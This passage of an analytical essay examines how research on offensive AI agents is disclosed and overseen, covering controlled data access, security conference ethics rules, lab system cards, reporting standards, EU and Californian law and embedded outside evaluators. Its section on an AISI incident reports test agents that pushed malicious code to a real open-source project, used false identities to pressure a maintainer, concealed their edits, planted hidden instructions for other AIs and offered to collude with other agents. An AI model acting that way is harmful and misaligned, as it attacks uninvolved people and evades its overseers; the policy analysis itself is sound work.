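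The team published the article but gave its sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Applicants for access must give IBBIS their name, institution and intended use. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The material is divided into several tiers by hazard. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of open data.

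Fouchier and Kawaoka's reviewers asked for restricted access after the papers were written and then looked for someone to run it. Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues had already arranged for IBBIS to manage access to their material. They no longer chose their own readers, which partly answers the objection that a team under criticism shouldn't control the evidence. However, they were not fully independent of IBBIS, because one of them worked there.

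A similar organisation could hold transcripts and repairs for offensive agents, but its task would be harder. The danger from the DNA study falls as suppliers install better software. Material about agents has no such fix, so the organisation might have to keep it much longer and would have less idea when to release it.

### What the security conferences ask

Researchers who study offensive agents have no established body of this kind, so their main gatekeepers are security conferences. The four leading ones are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

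*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces how four security conferences came to police ethics. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence. S&P and USENIX Security set up ethics committees in 2022, partly because of a controversy over University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel without consent. When reviewers flag a worrying paper, one or two committee members question its authors. The committee then advises the conference's chairs, who make the decision. NDSS also has a committee, while CCS leaves the matter to the chairs of its subject areas.

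The table shows what each conference asked of authors in 2026, according to Happe and Cito. "Conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or that the conference merely encourages authors to follow it.

| Item | USENIX Security | S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
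| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Approval by an ethics board | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Reporting of new flaws to vendors | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

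All four conferences may reject a paper that breaks their rules, but none requires every author to discuss misuse, the main worry about a failure analysis. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules for details and warns in its paper template that an ethics board's approval is neither strictly necessary nor always enough (ACM CCS). NDSS wants authors to "proactively anticipate and address" the possible harm from both doing and publishing their work.

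USENIX has the most detailed rules. Authors must explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it, and the organisers remind them that the right choice is sometimes not to publish finished work. The organisers also tell authors not to rely on what similar papers did, because better technology can make a once-acceptable choice harmful. That advice would weaken ethics statements that defend releasing a benchmark or an agent by citing earlier releases.

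The same conference also requires authors to share the data and code behind a paper with reviewers when they submit it, and acceptance depends on keeping this material public. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper can be rejected immediately if its authors do not share the material, even after conditional acceptance. Authors may withhold some of it if they explain why, for instance to keep an attack method from being used before defences are in place.

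That example fits software flaws better than failure analyses. A team that wanted to publish its diagnosis but keep its transcripts private would have to persuade reviewers that the general reason still applied. Even so, the rule is useful because a team must explain why it is withholding transcripts and cannot simply leave them unmentioned.

The ethics rules may not change much of what researchers do. When USENIX Security first required an ethics section, for its 2025 conference, it rejected over 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked one. Several of the 20 researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as having a language model write the section. Happe and Cito share this worry.

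### What preprints escape

A conference can't keep a paper's contents secret by rejecting it. USENIX lets authors post their paper publicly as a preprint while it is under review. If the ethics committee then decides that a repair described in the paper is too dangerous to publish, attackers may have had months to read it. At most, rejection denies the authors the prestige of a leading conference, which may make the next team more careful.

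Researchers can also skip the conferences. Of the 54 papers on offensive agents that Happe and Cito studied, 19 came from a search for preprints that a database of published research had missed. Those 19 released code or attack prompts more often than the others (68% versus 40%). They also discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, so researchers who avoid peer review aren't necessarily careless. Both differences may be due to chance because the groups are small.

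The field's conferences also have different rules. The ARTEMIS team and Huang and colleagues both presented their work at conferences outside security, so neither had to meet the rules of these four. A strict rule at USENIX Security alone would probably send some papers elsewhere. AI companies and government institutes, which test the strongest agents, usually publish on their own websites without going through a conference.

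### How far the comparison with biology holds

In 2012 Fouchier could plausibly say that his bird flu paper would be hard to misuse, because using it required a dangerous virus, a secure laboratory and unusual skill. Someone with a working agent scaffold needs none of these to apply a published repair, and can easily share the repaired scaffold with others. Full publication was therefore easier to defend for Fouchier's paper than it would be for a repair to a capable agent.

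An engineered flu virus could kill millions of people, and nobody could recall it once it spread. Most victims of a computer attack can restore their systems, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid may kill people. An agent's faults tend to matter for a shorter time than a virus's mutations, because new models remove many of them within months. These differences favour lighter rules for failure analyses than for gain-of-function research, while the ease of copying favours stricter ones.

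DNA suppliers can stop misuse even after a dangerous paper is published, because a reader may still have to order the material. Companies that run closed AI models can similarly screen requests, but attackers who use open-weight models avoid this screening.

American policy on pathogens also relies on the government's control of research funding. That control would have little effect on research into offensive agents, because the experiments are cheap enough to run without a grant.

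Governments have also tried to control attack software through export rules. Happe and colleagues describe how the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on the export of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software in 2013. The wording hindered routine security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and paying foreign researchers for finding them. After protests from researchers and major companies, the United States declined to implement the change as written, and negotiators narrowed it. The July 2026 pathogen policy drew a similar complaint. A rule covering "research that makes an attacking agent better" would have the same fault, because it would include much of the work on tools for authorised testing.

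Happe and colleagues propose a narrower approach modelled on the oversight of dual-use biology. Specially appointed ethics boards would evaluate how far a new security model might spread and be misused before its makers published it. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own, for example, should stay in isolated test environments. For failure analyses, a board could review only repairs that greatly improve an agent's attacks on well-defended systems. Scores, stages and general causes would not need its approval. The 2013 H5N1 framework was similarly limited, covering one kind of experiment on one strain of flu.

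The board could also act before the tests begin. Hantke and colleagues report a recurring complaint that ethical review happens only after researchers have finished, and cite proposals to register studies in advance and to create review boards shared by several institutions. Early review would help prevent accidents such as the attack by AISI's agent on real organisations. It would be less useful for deciding what to publish, because nobody knows beforehand why an agent will fail or how easy the failure will be to fix.

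A team could still decide before testing which levels of detail it would publish and who would hold the rest. At that point it would not yet have an exciting result and a strong reason to publish it. If the results were more dangerous than expected, the team would have to stop and consult the board, as American pathogen researchers must now consult their funders. The board would have to answer quickly, because a diagnosis like the one of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could be obsolete before a 90-day review ended.

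## How AI labs and government evaluators report, and whether redacted reports can be trusted

AI companies often publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Readers see only what the company has approved, sometimes with parts redacted, or removed before publication.

### How much the reports explain

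In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model could not complete a simulated industrial network and found no new exploit in a properly configured, fully patched test environment. The card did not explain what had stopped the model in either case.

The same model also failed AISI's test on an industrial range. AISI explained that the model had got stuck among the ordinary office systems, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A power company that read only the score might have felt safer than it should have. AISI also reported that the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and got through an average of 22 of its 32 steps.

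Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gave mainly scores. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of the 13 in a newer one. That zero could mean the model nearly solved all 13 or got nowhere. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra also gave scores, and readers had to turn to Irregular's assessment to learn that the model was weak at evasion.

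The American institute, part of NIST, tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI in December 2024. The model solved 45% of 40 *Cybench* tasks, against 35% for the best comparison model, and the institutes noted that the additional tasks it solved involved cryptography. The government has since renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Publisher | Example | Most detail given about failures |
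|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Scores, with the kinds of target that held out |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Scores; Irregular added a breakdown by skill |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Scores |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The stage where attempts stopped |
| American institute | o1, December 2024 | Scores, with the type of task |

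The table compares single documents, though each organisation has published others. In its transcript study, AISI explained the causes of failure without naming the models, but in its report on Mythos Preview it named the model and said little about causes. A legislator who wants to know whose agent failed and why will rarely find both in one document.

None of the five examples includes full transcripts of failed runs or the changes that fixed the failures. Evaluators often improve a scaffold before recording a final score, so a published score may reflect several fixes. Readers can't tell how many there were or how much each one raised the score.

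Fear of helping attackers explains only some of what reports leave out. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results of all kinds in *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the publisher had left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the developer supplied none of these settings and the outsider supplied 16.6%. Settings such as the maximum length of a reply are of almost no use to an attacker, so the omissions look more like habit than caution.

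The same audit found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had published the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in just over half the cases. The audit is not specific to cybersecurity, but a report on an offensive agent can leave out more settings than a report on a model answering exam questions.

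### STREAM and the missing cyber standard

Medical researchers reduced this kind of omission by agreeing on what every clinical trial report should contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied a three-page template to make the standard easy to follow.

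A company that follows STREAM explains which threat a test relates to and what result would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. It describes the questions and how answers are marked, names the exact version of the model, and states which safeguards were active. It also compares the model with people or explains why that wouldn't make sense. It records how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreement over what they mean.

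Some of these requirements would make a failed test much easier to interpret. The company must describe how it tried to get the best performance out of the model and report its results under other test conditions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a low score means the testers didn't try hard enough. Stating which safeguards were active would also help readers distinguish a refusal from a lack of skill, a confusion AISI found in its own transcripts.

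McCaslin and colleagues recommend a form of tiered release for details that could help someone do harm. The company leaves the details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that named party in the report. The disclosure ladder instead asks a committee to approve each restriction.

In the bakery example, the researchers could publish the score and give an institute the transcripts and the dictionary. The institute might then state that the failures had nothing to do with the bakery's security and that a small change had prevented most of them. The bakery would know not to relax, but attackers would know to look for a small change. The institute might therefore do better to confirm only that the score understates the danger.

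STREAM sets rules for reporting, not for testing, so a company could document a poor test perfectly. Several of its designers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, or for SecureBio, and both organisations might be asked to provide the statements that STREAM recommends. The designers therefore have an interest in that recommendation, though they also know from experience what evaluators need to see.

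McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend their standard, STREAM, to cybersecurity. Reuel and colleagues compare their own format with 15 other reporting tools and formats, which include STREAM but no equivalent for offensive agents. An extension may take more work than McCaslin and colleagues expect, because the first version of STREAM covers benchmarks. The result of an attack on a cyber range also depends on the scaffold, the limit on the length of a run, the access the agent starts with, whether anyone is defending the network, and who decides that an attack succeeded. A cyber standard would have to cover all of these. Readers know about the setup error in Zero Energy, for example, only because AISI chose to disclose it.

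### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require companies to report on the risks of their most advanced models but let them leave information out of the public version.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code lists offensive cyber abilities among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each such model, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For an agent, those samples can be transcripts.

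Signatories give the public only a summary of the report, where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards in general terms, but signatories may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The regulator could therefore read how an attack failed while the public learned only that the company judged the risk acceptable.

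California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law counts an autonomous cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. Most failures in a cyber range fall well below that threshold, though a company might mention them as evidence that its model is safe.

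California's SB 53 lets a company redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the full text for five years. The published reason is more useful to an outside reader than the EU's unexplained summary. But the EU's regulator receives the full report automatically, whereas in California the unredacted text stays with the company unless an official has grounds to demand it.

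Neither system requires a company to tell the public whether an agent failed because it lacked skill, refused, ran out of time or was given a broken test. A company could follow both sets of rules and publish little more than a score.

The EU Code also requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators receive little information about the model and can only question it. At the next, they see some of its internal workings and substantial documentation. At the highest, they receive comprehensive information and full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

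Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even an unredacted report would not reveal a dangerous ability that the evaluators had no time to find.

### AISI's incident report

The most detailed of these institutional accounts concerns a test that went wrong, and neither law required it. In August 2026 AISI described what its agents had done to real people and organisations the month before, and a separate technical report listed every case. AISI was first alerted by data transfers through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

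AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models. In the 10 affected runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but a maintainer refused it. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

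Agents also sent people files to try to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. They planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it had left.

The headline figure of 10 runs in 122 understates how often Mythos 5 behaved this way. It took part in 43 runs and accounted for 9 of the 10 affected, or about one in five of its runs. Even that rate isn't reliable, because later agents built on the work of earlier ones, so the runs were not independent. AISI published the numbers needed for this calculation, which a typical system card leaves out.

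AISI was also frank about its own part. It had switched off the developers' safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But AISI added that agents had misbehaved even when they had what they needed, so the mistake only partly explained the misbehaviour.

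The report also explains that the attacks failed because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public, suspecting it was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. Open-source maintainers can use this immediately by treating unfamiliar contributors who vouch for one another with suspicion. The explanation gives attackers little new information, since criminals have long used false identities and already know that a careful reviewer may catch them.

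AISI's public post omits the names of the targeted project and its maintainers, the malicious code, the agents' instructions and full transcripts. Of the five levels of detail, it gives the frequency, the stage where attempts stopped and the categories of cause. The only repairs AISI published were to its own tests, such as tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. Publishing these helps other evaluators avoid the same accident without improving an attacking agent.

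Before it published, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted the people the agent had approached. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. It still published within weeks, which a company facing lawsuits or a fall in its share price might have found harder. AISI has a reputation to protect too, and its report described it as a capable organisation with strong safety practices. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

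SB 53 would not have required a company to report similar events publicly. It requires developers to tell a state agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the state keeps those reports out of public records, and the law's definition of such incidents mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. An incident in which a maintainer refuses the malicious code and nobody is injured would probably not qualify as one.

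### Letting assessors inside

A reader who can't see the redacted material may still trust someone who has seen it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of its sources said that the information a company considers most valuable can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

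On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

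OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors. The terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment for the work. Its staff can read transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access.

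| Assessor | Access | What the company can restrict | What the assessor can tell the public anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, tests and transcripts | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions |
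| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, with possible delays to publication | The conditions and limits of its work |

The rule on internal models is the most restrictive for anyone interested in offensive agents, because a company's unreleased models may be its most capable. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will read them. The public will have to wait until OpenAI releases the model, which may never happen.

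Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the team's right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of the agreement. That right has already been useful. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access, which might leave the team unable to establish whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Readers of Apollo's eventual report will know that an inconclusive result may be due to the team's limited access.

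Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought the arrangement might satisfy a separate commitment OpenAI had made at the White House, but not Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

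These projects mostly examine whether models deceive people or escape control, and whether AI is speeding up research. OpenAI has also had outsiders test offensive cyber abilities, as it explained in its account of the tests before GPT-5's release. It might not let such testers describe the causes of failure on the same terms as Transluce, since those causes could help attackers as well as competitors.

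### What an assessor's word is worth

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

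Earlier reviews lost much less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Such a statement is almost no burden to a company when the redactions are trivial, and when they aren't, readers learn from it that they are relying on METR's judgement.

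A company can also mislead by summarising its findings too confidently, even if it removes nothing important. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, treated it as more likely too high than too low, and then said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

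METR's October review of another part of the same document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was less favourable about Anthropic's monitoring, based on examples withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it did not change the conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers learned of the weakness only because the company allowed publication.

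Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape control. An honest assessor with full access could still be wrong, and outsiders could not find the error.

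Her argument applies less to some cyber results. An assessor can usually confirm from the transcript whether an agent captured a flag, refused the task or hit its time limit, so a short signed statement can replace much of the evidence for scores and stages. Explaining a failure takes more judgement, and specialists who read the same transcripts often disagree. If a company publishes a cause but withholds every transcript, an assessor's endorsement shows only that one more team found the explanation convincing.

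A company that has repaired a failing agent has both a safety reason to redact the repair, because attackers could copy it, and a commercial reason, because competitors could. If the company just leaves the passage out, readers can't tell which reason was decisive. SB 53 helps by requiring a stated justification, though a company can cite public safety and trade secrets together. An assessor who has read the passage could say whether the safety reason would have been enough on its own, but none of the published terms expressly gives assessors that task.
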